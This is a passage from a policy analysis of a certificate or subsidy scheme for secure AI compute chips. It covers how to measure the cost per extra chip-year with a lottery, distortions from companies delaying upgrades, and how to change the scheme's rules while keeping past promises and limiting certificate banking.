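
additional share of certificates = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

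Here the share is 25/70, or 36%, so each additional chip-year costs $876 divided by that share, or $2,453. With 100 companies in each group, chance alone gives the effect a 95% range of about 12 to 38 percentage points, so the cost could be from roughly $1,600 to $5,200.

The evaluator has to count every company in each group, including those that won a place and never upgraded. Dropping them would bring back self-selection.

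Waiting can also distort the result. If ten companies in the second group postpone an upgrade so that they can be paid for it next year, 55 would have complied without the scheme, not 45. The true effect is then 15 points and the cost $4,088. The regulator could let waiting companies upgrade early without losing their place, but some would then upgrade because they expected the money, making the effect look too small. Refusing the second group for the full three years would give a clearer answer. This is harsher, but easier to justify when the budget can't cover everyone.

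A lottery wouldn't work for the largest companies, because there are too few of them. The regulator could instead choose sites at random within each company, but the company might then move secure chips or staff between sites. So the regulator would also have to measure the company's whole fleet, and its evidence about the companies that hold most AI compute would still be weak.

Following up with refused applicants costs much less. If most operators that failed the investment test do the retrofit anyway, the refusals were correct. If most abandon it, the test is too strict.

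### Changing the rules and keeping promises

When EPA dropped Option A, it still recognised the option for credits from 2013 and 2014, to avoid penalising companies that had already relied on it. A compute scheme could follow the same principle by recording which version of the rules applied to each certificate. New rules would cover new applications immediately, while approved chips would keep their terms until their payment period ended.

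Standard-setters for company climate targets prefer to give long notice of rule changes. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Overview of the commodity certificate landscape* (2026) describes a draft that would let companies match their clean electricity to their use annually until 2030 and hourly after that. A similar delay in compute would allow most of the chips that will exist in 2030 to be certified under a faulty rule, and operators would hurry to apply before it changed. Tightening the rule on the day the change is announced would prevent the rush.

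If the regulator approved the early buyer for three years under a faulty form and noticed the fault after one, keeping its promise for the other two years would cost $140.16 million. The regulator could save some of that by publishing in advance how far the rate can fall, as suggested earlier.

Old certificates can also undermine a new rule. Most US electricity certificate systems set no expiry date, so a buyer could store cheap certificates from before a rule change and use them for years. The same draft climate standard would require companies to retire certificates within 24 months of production. If compute certificates had that limit, the last ones issued under a faulty rule would expire two years after the chip-hours they covered.
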